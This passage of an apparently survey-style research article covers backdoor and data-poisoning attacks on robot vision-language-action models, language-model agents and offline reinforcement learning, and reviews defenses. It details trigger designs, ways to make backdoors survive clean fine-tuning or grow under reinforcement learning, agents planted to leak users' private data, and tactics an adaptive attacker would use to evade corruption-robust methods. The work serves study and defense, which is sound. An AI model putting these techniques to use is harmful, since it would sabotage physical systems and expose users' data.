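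Poisoning *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it, also seems to be largely unstudied. A false demonstration could distort the inferred reward and so change behavior in situations that no demonstration covers. Existing research deals mainly with demonstrators who are honest but imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, combines demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators without assuming that any of them is optimal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes earlier methods that learn from failed attempts, but those methods need someone to label the failures. An attacker would label the poisoned demonstrations as successes, and in a clean-label attack those labels would be correct.

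## Do these attacks work on large robot models and language-model agents?

A vision-language-action model learns to act in much the same way as the small cloned policies above. A developer usually downloads a VLA that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of robot demonstrations, then fine-tunes it on perhaps a hundred or two demonstrations of the task at hand. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write the training loss as

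minimize over θ: −E[log p_θ(a | I, T, s)]

Here I is the camera image, T the written instruction, s the positions of the arm's joints, a the demonstrated action and θ the model's weights. This is the behavior cloning loss with more inputs, and an attacker can put a trigger in any of them. The action is often seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it is closed. OpenVLA, an early open model, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts the bin as if it were the next word. Newer models such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 output the numbers directly.

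### How the published robot attacks differ

Several groups have planted backdoors in these models. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-runs two earlier attacks, BadVLA and TabVLA, and introduces a new one, BackdoorVLA. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces INFUSE, which plants the backdoor in a base model before anyone downloads it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with BackdoorVLA and another earlier attack, GoBA.

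| Attack | Trigger | What the robot does | What the attacker controls in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA | Red dot, word, or both | Opens its gripper | Data |
| GoBA | Object | Follows a chosen trajectory | Data |
| BackdoorVLA | Object and phrase | Follows a chosen trajectory | Data |
| State Backdoor | Arm's starting pose | Fails the task | Data |
| BadVLA | Object or pixel patch | Fails the task | Data and training process |
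| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Specially designed object | Follows a chosen trajectory | Data and fine-tuning |
| INFUSE | Object | Fails the task | Weights of the base model |

The first four attacks, like the smolVLA attack described earlier, suit someone who contributes demonstrations. The other three require a dishonest model publisher or an insider.

### One benchmark, three models

Li, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and tested the attacks on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. BadVLA made the robot fail at least 98% of the time on average for all three models, though this measure also includes tasks the model would have failed anyway.

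BackdoorVLA sets a harder goal, which is for the robot to complete a sequence of movements that the attacker chose, such as picking up a different object. The table shows how often the robot did so, averaged over the four suites.

| Model | Object as trigger | Phrase as trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| SpatialVLA | 47% | 59% | 52% |
| π0-fast | 42% | 55% | 48% |

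The phrase alone worked best in every model, even better than the phrase and object together. The phrase is probably easier to learn because its tokens are the same every time, while an object looks different from each angle.

Success with both triggers was 82% on the Object suite but only 28% on the Long suite. Part of the reason is that a backdoor can't make a robot do tasks beyond the model's ability. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the Long tasks without a trigger, so its 21% success rate on the attacker's tasks is about as high as anyone could expect. But π0-fast completed 74% of the Goal tasks normally and only 10% of the attacker's, so limited ability doesn't explain every failure.

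These numbers may overstate what an attacker could achieve by altering data alone, because a contributor of demonstrations can't choose when the developer stops training. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor strengthened early in training and then weakened, and they chose a training length for each model that balanced attack success against the resources used in training.

### The arm's starting pose as a trigger

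Guo and colleagues used a slightly unusual starting position of the robot arm as the trigger, which a maintenance technician could set during calibration. An object used as a trigger can look different under new lighting, and someone may notice it. They used a stand-in model to search for a small change in the joint angles that it could learn as a trigger, so they didn't need to know the victim's model. In the poisoned demonstrations, the arm moves in the opposite direction at every step.

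They poisoned 10% of the demonstrations for five tasks on a real SO-101 arm, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and trained five models on each task. Across the 25 combinations of task and model, the trigger made the robot fail in 89.5–98.3% of trials, with only one combination at or below 90%. Without the trigger, success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. Two of the five models, ACT and a diffusion policy, are smaller imitation-learning policies that people don't usually count as VLAs. The diffusion policy failed in 90–94% of triggered trials, in one of the few direct tests of poisoned demonstrations on that kind of policy.

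An attack counts as successful whenever the robot fails, and the comparison doesn't include a failure rate for clean models starting from the same odd pose. Ordinary failures may therefore account for some of the reported success, especially in simulation. On LIBERO's Long suite, the poisoned ACT policy failed 51.7% of tasks without the trigger, while the reported attack success was 45.7%. If the 45.7% counts all failures, the trigger did no harm on that suite. On the real arm, clean models succeeded in 80–100% of ordinary trials, so ordinary failures can explain much less of the effect.

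Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, re-ran the attack on SmolVLA with 20% of demonstrations poisoned. It succeeded on 86% of held-out frames in a cube-sorting dataset and 74% in a pick-and-place dataset, but these tests covered single recorded frames rather than complete runs. TabVLA and another attack, SilentDrift, didn't reliably plant a backdoor at their original poisoning rate of 2%. TabVLA produced the attacker's action on 73% of triggered pick-and-place frames, but the model was right on only 56% of clean frames, so it hadn't learned to distinguish triggered frames from clean ones.

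Syeda and Elmahallawy also designed backdoors that need several triggers at once. The most demanding one requires an altered pose reading, a faint image pattern and a code word, and another code word switches it off. It worked on 71% and 63% of frames in the two datasets. However, they fed the altered pose to the model at every step, wherever the arm really was, which an attacker who only sets the arm's starting position couldn't do.

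### One percent of the demonstrations

In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported a chosen-trajectory attack that poisons only 1% of demonstrations. When a certain object is in view, the robot ignores its instruction, picks up that object and puts it on a plate. These are the results for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Spatial suite, with 500 triggered and 500 normal runs for each attack:

| Model | Chosen trajectory completed | Instructed task failed with trigger | Instructed task completed without trigger |
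|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| GoBA | 7.6% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| BackdoorVLA | 14.8% | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | 86.4% | 96.2% | 95.2% |

The 86.4% success rate depends on the attacker controlling the training as well as poisoning the data. The attacker first uses the model's gradients to adjust the object's texture, size and position until it strongly attracts the model's attention. The attacker then fine-tunes the model, training separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations so that the clean majority can't overwhelm the backdoor, and merges them into one ordinary-looking model. With the original object instead of the adjusted one, success was 20.4%. With the adjusted object and a single set of added weights, it was 68.8%. The 68.8% result suggests what a contributor might achieve by using a public model to design the object,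 but it may depend on a training loss that an ordinary developer wouldn't use.

With 1% of demonstrations poisoned, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, the two attacks that only alter data, rarely got the robot to finish the attacker's task, but they made it fail the instructed task about nine times in ten. The robot nearly always moved toward the trigger object and then failed at a later stage, such as releasing it or setting it down. Poisoning 1% of demonstrations can therefore be enough to disrupt a large robot model, but at that rate attackers have so far needed to control the training as well to reliably control a whole trajectory.

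### From the simulator to a real arm

Most of these groups also tried their attacks on physical robots.

| Attack | Model | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA | π0-fast | 94% | 20% |
| BackdoorVLA | π0-fast | 48% | 50% |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | 80% | 57.5% |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA | 95% | 80% |
| State Backdoor | Five models | 43–90% | 90–98% |

There is no standard way to predict an attack's success on a real robot from its success in simulation. The tasks differed between the two settings, and sometimes the triggers did too. TabVLA used a red dot in the simulator and a blue cube on a real table. BackdoorVLA also worked on a real Franka arm, but Li, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on only a few tasks with the same kinds of object, and the robot completed its normal task only 60% of the time.

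Huang, Chen and colleagues ran the most informative physical test, because it distinguished controlling the robot from only making it fail. They used 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 triggered trials, the robot failed its instructed task 72 times and completed the attacker's task 46 times. It also failed 40% of trials without the trigger, so the 72 failures overstate the attack's effect. The 46 completions are stronger evidence, since a robot is unlikely to put an unmentioned cup on a plate by accident. The completion rate ranged from 40% to 70% across tasks, and with only 80 trials, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

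In all these tests the researchers placed the trigger themselves, in a setting like the one where they recorded the demonstrations. Huang, Chen and colleagues note that they did not study unfamiliar surroundings. The physical results show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would work in someone else's factory.

### Agents trained on recorded tool use

A language-model agent browses websites, runs commands or calls other software to carry out a user's request. Developers often train these agents on *traces*, which are recordings that pair each observation, such as a web page or a tool's output, with the action that followed. This is imitation learning, but the model outputs text instead of motor torques. Because human demonstrations are expensive, developers often have a strong "teacher" model produce the traces, then train a smaller "student" model on them.

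*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways to plant harmful behavior in a language-model agent. An attacker can contribute poisoned traces, release a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with a website or tool that the teacher will visit while producing demonstrations. In the last case, the attacker needs no access to the dataset, because hidden instructions on the page cause the teacher to take a harmful action, which the developer's own system records as a demonstration. In most tests, the planted behavior was sending the user's private information to an outside server. The tests used τ-Bench, where agents handle customer service requests with tools, and WebArena, where they navigate websites.

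Attacks that poisoned traces directly needed few poisoned samples, and the leak rate jumped once there were enough. In a τ-Bench training set of about 4,000 samples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 caused a leak in 1% of tasks, but 100 caused a leak in 97%. On WebArena, 454 poisoned steps out of about 45,000 caused a leak in 99% of tasks. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones, so a test of task performance would not have exposed them. Larger models were no safer. At a 5% poisoning rate on τ-Bench, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked in 47% of tasks, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion leaked in over 99%.

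The tampered-environment attack succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 92% on WebArena. But the trigger in this test was the hidden instruction itself, and some agents obey such instructions without poisoning. The students obeyed them 17% and 41% of the time before training, so the poisoning accounts for the increase above those rates.

Some backdoors were much harder to plant. When the trigger was a string of random-looking codes instead of natural text, 5% poisoning caused a leak in only 8% of WebArena tasks. An agent poisoned to visit the attacker's website did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

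The agents in these tests were not very capable. The one trained in the tampered WebArena environment completed only 16% of its tasks. A company could block connections to unknown servers, which would stop this particular leak. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead choose an action the agent must be allowed to take anyway, such as sending an email.

### When the developer trains further on clean data

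A backdoor in a base model is useful to an attacker only if it survives the user's own training, and in robot models it often doesn't. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that after users fine-tuned OpenVLA on clean LIBERO demonstrations, BadVLA's attack success rate averaged only 32%. State Backdoor also became less effective after long fine-tuning.

INFUSE survives clean fine-tuning because the attacker trains the backdoor into the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. Fine-tuning changes the parts that produce actions 100 to 1,000 times as much as the parts that process images and language. The attack's average success after clean fine-tuning was 95%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues measure success by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one, so ordinary failures don't inflate the figure. The attack by Huang, Chen and colleagues also largely survived, with 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning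 lowering its success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%.

Evidence is mixed on whether clean fine-tuning removes backdoors from software agents. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early agent backdoor, BadAgent, that hardly weakened under clean fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning cut success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in three coding models. One possible reason is that Boisvert and colleagues started from models trained on 25% or 50% poisoned data, which may have made their backdoors unusually strong.

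Zhan and colleagues explain survival with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(G_b · G_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's action. G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and η is the step size. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposing directions. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if it starts out strong and its gradient doesn't oppose the clean one. Attackers can prepare a model to meet both conditions before releasing it. When Zhan and colleagues did this, attack success after clean fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 7% to 37% in the 30-billion-parameter model.

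However, planting the original backdoor in the larger model cut the number of coding problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, which would have looked suspicious.

### Erased, rerouted or intact

Further training can also change what a trigger does. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will remove the unknown backdoor too.

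In 115 experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model, planting a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In about 19% of cases, the first trigger survived but now set off the second backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting. About 15% of the first backdoors persisted and 10% partly survived. (The paper prints the last three figures without percent signs, but they fit the total only as percentages.) When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the first backdoor never persisted intact. Attackers can improve their odds by planting several backdoors at once, which lowered the erasure rate to about 36%.

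Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The defender trained some models to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action. Those models still recognized the trigger every time, so a harmless response doesn't show that a model no longer detects it.

### When ordinary reinforcement learning makes it worse

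Many developers follow fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns a high reward as the agent attempts tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' coding models, this hardly changed the backdoors that remained. The largest rise for an ordinary backdoor was from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance with 100 test cases. Boisvert and colleagues saw the same on τ-Bench, where task success rose from 35% to 45% while the leak rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the reward depended only on completing tasks, so nothing penalized the leak.

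The result is very different if the planted behavior itself earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on poisoned data that taught them to send questions to a server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models used the server at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, so using it could earn reward during reinforcement learning. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer in four uses the server and is the only correct one, it scores 1 against an average of 0.25, and training makes the model more likely to use the server again.

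By the end of reinforcement learning, both models sent nearly every training question to the server. On unfamiliar kinds of question, Qwen did so about 20% of the time and Haiku 13%. In a version with a trigger phrase, Qwen's rate was 30% with the phrase and zero without it, while Haiku's was 73% with the phrase and about 7% without it. The attacker had no access to the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training code.

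The server could also influence what the model learned. When it added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its answers, Qwen's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%. This part of the attack failed on Haiku, which refused to copy the advertisement.

Training can't reward an action the model never tries, so reinforcement learning can amplify a backdoor only if the model already acts on it sometimes. When Lai and colleagues used less poison in the first stage, the same reinforcement learning run did not amplify the backdoor. They also gave the attacker favorable conditions, since the model could reach the internet during training and the server held the correct answer to every training and test question. Developers could stop this attack by blocking outside connections during training, but they would probably miss it if they tested for the behavior only before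 reinforcement learning.

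## Can training methods be made to tolerate corrupted data?

Several newer training methods lose much less performance than standard ones when part of the data is corrupted. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner generally can't do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it knows how much of the data may be corrupted.

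### Two explanations for the same log

Suppose a log holds 1,000 records of a single decision. Action A appears in ten records, each with a reward of 1, and action B appears in the other 990, with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is clean, A is the better action. But the log would look exactly the same if A really earned 0 and an attacker who could alter 1% of the records had changed all ten of its rewards to 1.

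An algorithm that reliably finds the best action in clean data has to choose A. If the log is poisoned, the algorithm loses 0.5 per decision, even though 99% of the records show the right action, B. A log ten times as large with the same proportions would be just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues generalize the example by showing that, for any corrupted share up to one half, every algorithm whose error vanishes on clean data has some problem on which it loses at least 0.5 with a probability of at least one quarter.

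A developer who knows ε can allow for the worst case. Zhang and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from each action's estimated value. In the one-decision example, leaving out constants, the penalty is √(ε/ν), where ν is the action's share of the log. With ε = 0.01, the penalty is 1 for A and about 0.1 for B. This lowers A's value to 0 and B's to about 0.4, so the algorithm picks B, which is the wrong choice if the log was clean. The developer still can't tell whether the log was clean, but knowing ε helps them judge how cautious to be about the rarely logged action.

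An online learner can avoid the problem by trying both actions equally often. An attacker who alters 1% of all records can then alter at most 2% of A's records, which moves A's average by about 0.02. Good coverage has the same effect offline. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the log covers every state and action well enough, a robust algorithm works without being given ε. Its error is at most proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the log covers its least-covered part. For a table of values, ξ is the fraction of records that contain the rarest state-action pair.

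This guarantee is weak for large problems. With 1,000 state-action pairs, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the log, so an attacker who can alter 0.1% of the records can alter every record of that pair. Unlike in robust supervised learning, the unavoidable loss therefore grows with the number of features d that describe the problem, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

The loss can be much smaller if only a few of the features matter. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound that grows with √(sε) instead of √(dε), where d is the total number of features, s is the number that matter, and ε is the share of corrupted trajectories. If ten of 10,000 features matter, that factor is about 32 times smaller. The logged data only has to cover one good policy. The result is purely theoretical, though.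 The method's settings still depend on ε, and there is no known way to run it efficiently with such limited coverage.

### RIQL's changes to IQL

Most practical methods don't take ε as an input. They rely on false records standing out, for example by producing extreme values. RIQL, Yang and colleagues' repaired version of IQL, makes three changes, each aimed at a weakness they had seen in IQL.

**Observation normalization** rescales every state feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without it, features with large values can dominate the network's input. Normalization had shown little benefit in earlier tests on clean data, but it helped IQL under most kinds of corruption.

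**The Huber loss** deals with the extreme Bellman targets that false next states produce. For a gap x between the target and the current estimate, the loss is:

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

With the Huber loss, a record's influence on the estimate stops growing once its error exceeds the threshold δ. In the earlier example of nine correct records and one whose target is 99 too high, the Huber loss with δ = 1 reduces the estimate's error from 9.9 to about 0.1.

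But the Huber loss pulls the estimate toward the majority of records, even when those records are false. If six of the ten records are false in the same way, the squared loss gives an error of about 59 and the Huber loss gives one of about 98. Yang and colleagues prove that the Huber loss recovers the correct values from enough data even when errors are extreme. However, their proof assumes that the errors average to zero, and a deliberate attacker would make sure they don't.

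**A quantile over several Q-functions** replaces IQL's minimum of two estimates, which could drive values toward large negative numbers when next states were corrupted. RIQL trains three or five Q-networks and uses a low estimate, but usually not the lowest. If five networks estimate 20, 46, 50, 51 and 54, the 0.25 quantile is 46. The networks disagree more about corrupted records, so using the quantile lowers the value of those records and reduces their weight when the policy imitates the log. Unlike ordinary pessimism, which penalizes actions missing from the data, this penalty also applies to recorded actions.

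RIQL improved on IQL most where IQL had been weakest. With random errors in 30% of next states, the average score rose from 18.6 to 57.6. With errors in the states, it rose only from 33.5 to 39.4, below the unmodified decision transformer's 51.1. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four fields and removed one of RIQL's changes at a time, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most. RIQL takes only about 6% longer to train than IQL.

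### Giving suspicious records less weight

TRACER, from Yang, Wang and colleagues, learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single Q-value. It also learns to predict the recorded state, action and reward from that distribution and the other fields, so an error in any of them can show up as uncertainty about the value. TRACER measures this uncertainty by the distribution's entropy H, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and multiplies part of each record's loss by 1/exp(H). That weight is 0.61 for an entropy of 0.5 and 0.22 for an entropy of 1.5.

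To check whether entropy identifies corrupted data, the researchers drew batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records. As training went on, the corrupted half had the higher average entropy in a growing share of batches, though the share fluctuated. This shows a difference between averages, but an individual corrupted record could still have low entropy.

The robust decision transformer (RDT) of Xu, Yang and colleagues uses prediction error instead. It makes three changes to the decision transformer:

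- During training, it randomly switches off part of the internal representation of each input, so that the model can't depend too heavily on any one false value.
- It weights each recorded action and reward by exp(−β × error²), where the error is the gap between the record and the model's prediction. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99 and an error of 2 gives 0.02.
- If the error is far above average, it permanently replaces the recorded action or reward with the model's own prediction.

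RDT doesn't correct states, because they have too many dimensions to predict reliably. Its correction step could also overwrite rare but correct actions, since these can be as hard to predict as false ones. In a driving log that is mostly straight road, for example, the model might replace some of the turns.

On the small datasets described earlier, with 30% of transitions randomly corrupted, RDT averaged 57.8 and the plain decision transformer averaged 45.1. RIQL averaged only 29.3, slightly below behavior cloning at 31.1, so its robustness seems to depend on plenty of data. RDT's largest gain over the plain decision transformer was against adversarial actions, where it scored 45.3 compared with 22.1.

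### Changing the optimizer or repairing the log

In November 2025, Xu and Chen proposed leaving the data and the loss function alone and changing only how the network is optimized. They suspect that corrupted data leads training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. *Sharpness-aware minimization* looks for flatter ones:

minimize over θ: max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e)

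At each step, the optimizer finds a small change e to the weights θ, within a radius ρ, that raises the loss L as much as possible. It then calculates the gradient at θ + e and uses it to update the original weights. Xu and Chen apply this only to the state-value network, where it worked best.

Xu and Chen tested the method with corruption in the states alone and in a mixture of states, actions and rewards. IQL's average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. RIQL's rose less, from 34.0 to 39.5 and from 38.2 to 40.1 respectively. RIQL got worse in four of its 12 tests, although Xu and Chen call the improvements consistent. In their runs, plain RIQL was no better than plain IQL under random corruption. One reason may be that they didn't corrupt next states, where RIQL has its biggest advantage.

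*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs the log before training. The researchers first tested an ideal case in which a developer could identify and delete every corrupted record. This didn't fully restore performance, especially on small datasets, and sequence models such as the decision transformer failed because the deletions left gaps in the trajectories.

ADG therefore reconstructs the false records with *diffusion models*, networks that learn to remove noise:

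1. Add a lot of extra noise to the whole log, so that clean and corrupted records look nearly alike, and train a model to predict the noise.
2. Use that model to estimate how much noise each original record contains, judging it together with the steps around it, and flag the records with the most.
3. Train an ordinary diffusion model on the remaining records and use it to rewrite the flagged ones.

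The amount of noise in step 1 is a compromise, because too little lets the model learn the corruption as if it were real data, and too much hides the information needed to detect it. Compared with perfect filtering, training on the repaired log worked about as well for methods that learn Q-functions and much better for sequence models. The theory behind ADG assumes that the corruption is Gaussian noise, but deliberately forged records may not fit that assumption.

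In other recent work, He and colleagues adapted RIQL for policies that continue to learn online from corrupted experience, and report scores about 17% higher than RIQL combined with a standard method for online learning. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), by Nika, Mandal and colleagues, extends these ideas to several agents that learn from people's preferences. One of its algorithms repeatedly fits a model and sets aside the share ε of the records that fit worst, so the developer again has to supply ε.

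### Scores under matching conditions

Four methods can be compared directly because researchers tested them on the same medium-replay logs for the three walking robots, with the same 30% corruption rate and error size. The last column averages the results of tests with random and adversarial errors in all four fields.

| Method | Clean data (estimate) | One field, random | One field, adversarial | All four fields |
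|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24 | 23.7 | 20.5 | 16.0 |
| IQL | 62 | 43.6 | 33.1 | 18.3 |
| RIQL | 72 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| TRACER | – | 61.1 | 58.1 | 24.5 |

The clean scores are rough estimates from the average losses that Yang and colleagues report. These estimates suggest that RIQL also does better than IQL on clean data, so robustness may explain only part of its lead on corrupted data.

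TRACER beats RIQL by only one or two points when one field is corrupted, and in several individual tests, scores varied by more than that between training runs. Its advantage is clearer when all four fields are corrupted, but every method does badly in that case. RIQL gets less than a third of its estimated score with clean data and is only about four points ahead of behavior cloning.

### Were the settings chosen with the corruption in mind?

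Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for RIQL and chose one for each robot, each corrupted field and each type of attack. They kept IQL's main settings fixed, so some of RIQL's lead may come from tuning. A developer wouldn't know which field an attacker had changed, and so couldn't match the settings to the attack in this way.

How the threshold δ is chosen matters because the best value was generally 0.1 for false states or actions and 1 for false next states. Selecting it separately for each test gives the algorithm indirect information about the corruption, much as supplying ε would. This doesn't rule the method out, since one combination did well in most tests with all four fields corrupted. Xu and Chen likewise chose the radius ρ separately for each robot and for random and adversarial corruption, using values from 0.1 to 1.

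When Yang and colleagues doubled the maximum size of adversarial action errors, RIQL's score also fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper.

### What an adaptive attacker would do differently

The "adversarial" errors in these tests were not designed to defeat the defenses. In the RIQL tests, for example, none of them took RIQL itself into account. An attacker who knew the defense could avoid whatever makes false records stand out:

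- Against the Huber loss, make many moderate changes instead of a few extreme ones, or outnumber the correct records of a rarely logged action.
- Against RIQL's quantile or TRACER's entropy weights, make the false records agree with one another, so that they cause little uncertainty.
- Against RDT, keep each change small enough that the prediction error stays below the correction threshold.
- Against ADG, alter neighboring steps together so that the sequence still looks natural.

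In a BAFFLE-style backdoor attack, nearly all records with the trigger show the same kind of bad action, so there may be no correct majority for the Huber loss to favor and little disagreement between Q-networks. RDT might still help if its weights suppress the bad actions before the model learns to predict them. The main experiments on RIQL, TRACER, RDT and sharpness-aware training don't include triggers, so their scores are not evidence of protection against backdoors.

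An adaptive test would give the attacker the full training method and its settings, and let them corrupt a fixed number of transitions or trajectories. The developer would have to choose the settings before learning which fields were corrupted. The attacker would then train the defended algorithm on many candidate poisoned logs and keep the one that did the most harm. For a backdoor, the test would measure the poisoned policy's performance with and without the trigger, and a clean policy's performance with the same trigger.

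Such a test would take a lot of computing. One full RIQL training run takes nearly eight hours at the speed Yang and colleagues report for Hopper, so trying 100 candidate logs with four runs each would take about 128 days on one machine. Shorter runs could rule out many of the weaker candidates, though.

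## Can poisoned data and backdoored policies be detected and repaired?

Besides using corruption-tolerant training, a developer can look for false records before training, search the trained policy for a backdoor, or watch for a trigger while the policy runs. Few researchers have tested such defenses on policies poisoned through an offline dataset, and the results against BAFFLE are mostly poor.

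### Checking the log before training

Control logs follow rules that a set of labeled photographs does not, which makes some simple checks possible. There seem to be no published tests of these checks on poisoned offline RL logs, so the predictions below are based on how the attacks work.

If the reward is a known function of states and actions, the developer can recalculate each reward and compare it with the logged value. This would flag most BAFFLE records, because BAFFLE gives them all the same reward whatever the robot did. But overwriting the false rewards would probably leave the backdoor in place, because each record would still pair a bad action with the next state that followed a good one.

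In a dynamics check, the developer tests for that mismatch directly by predicting each next state with a model f and inspecting the transitions with the largest error, ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖. The model should come from known physics or trusted data, since one fitted to the suspect log may learn the forgeries too. Small changes to actions, like those in the attack by Zhao and colleagues, could stay within the model's normal error. If the log stores next states separately, the developer can run a simpler test without a model by checking that the next state of step 199 equals the state of step 200. They won't match if the attacker wrote a trigger into only one of them.

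Gong and colleagues recommend that a dataset's owner publish its *hash*, a short string calculated from the file. If anyone alters the data after release, the altered file's hash will not match the published one. An attacker who controls the download page could replace the published hash too, so users should get it from somewhere else. Recording who contributed each episode also lets a developer limit any one person's share, or remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be malicious.

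Finally, the developer can keep some trusted recordings out of the training set and compare the policy's actions with them.

| Check | Would probably catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate rewards | Policy contrast attack; BAFFLE with its usual rewards | Poisoned demonstrations; BAFFLE with the original rewards kept |
| Test the dynamics | BAFFLE; other edits to single transitions | Reward-only attacks; harmful episodes that someone really recorded |
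| Compare hashes | Any edit made after publication | Poison from the publisher or an earlier contributor |
| Track contributors | A deletion request that removes only the camouflage for a backdoor | One attacker with several accounts |
| Hold out trusted data | Attacks that ruin normal performance, such as removing rare sequences | Backdoors whose trigger is absent from the trusted data |

If a demonstrator actually drops an item whenever a certain object is in view, the recorded demonstrations would pass the reward, dynamics and hash checks. To detect the poisoning, someone would have to notice that the object and the mistake always occur together.

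### Looking for poison in a network's activations

*Activation clustering*, a method from image classification, looks for such patterns automatically. It screens the training records, but needs a network already trained on them. Gong and colleagues applied it to BAFFLE as follows:

1. Train a policy on the suspect data.
2. Feed observations to the policy and save the outputs of its second-to-last layer, called activations.
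3. Compress each set of activations to three numbers, keeping the directions in which they vary most.
4. Divide the results into two clusters.
5. If one cluster holds less than 35% of the observations, flag it as poisoned.

They also tried *spectral signatures*, which removes the records whose activations lie farthest out along the main direction of variation. They set it to remove 1.2 times the number of poisoned records, but a real developer wouldn't know how many records were poisoned.

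They scored both methods with F1, which combines the share of flagged records that are poisoned (precision) with the share of poisoned records that are flagged (recall) and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over both methods and nine algorithms, F1 was 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on HalfCheetah, 0.21 on Walker2d and 0.34 on Carla-Lane, the driving task. If 10% of records are poisoned and a method flags 12% at random, F1 is about 0.11, so at that poisoning rate the results on Hopper and HalfCheetah were no better than guessing.

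Some individual results were much better than the averages. On Carla-Lane, activation clustering detected the poison perfectly for CQL and almost perfectly for IQL (0.94) and TD3+BC (0.92), but detected none for AWAC, BCQ or BEAR. Gong and colleagues suggest that the white square used as the trigger stands out more than altered velocities do. A developer could train several algorithms on the same log to screen it, but would then have to decide which algorithm's results to trust.

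This method suits classifiers better than policies that output torques, because classifiers have a fixed list of labels. Among images labeled "stop sign", the poisoned ones got that label for a different reason from the rest, so they may form their own cluster. A walking robot's activations may also split into clusters without any poisoning, for example between moments with a foot on the ground and moments in the air, so the smaller cluster could be normal data.

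*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses a driving log to test two other training-time defenses against a backdoor triggered by a pattern of movement by other vehicles. One defense smooths the recorded vehicle paths, and the other limits unusually large gradients and adds noise to them. Smoothing helped somewhat, especially when the planted action was sudden braking, but the paper reports that neither defense was sufficient.

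### Searching for the trigger after training

A developer who has only the finished policy can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, another method from image classification, searches for the smallest change that makes every input produce the same chosen output. If one output needs an unusually small change, that change may be a trigger. The method flagged only two of the 36 policies that Gong and colleagues poisoned with BAFFLE, one on Walker2d and one on Carla-Lane. BAFFLE's bad action differs from state to state, so there is no single output to search for.

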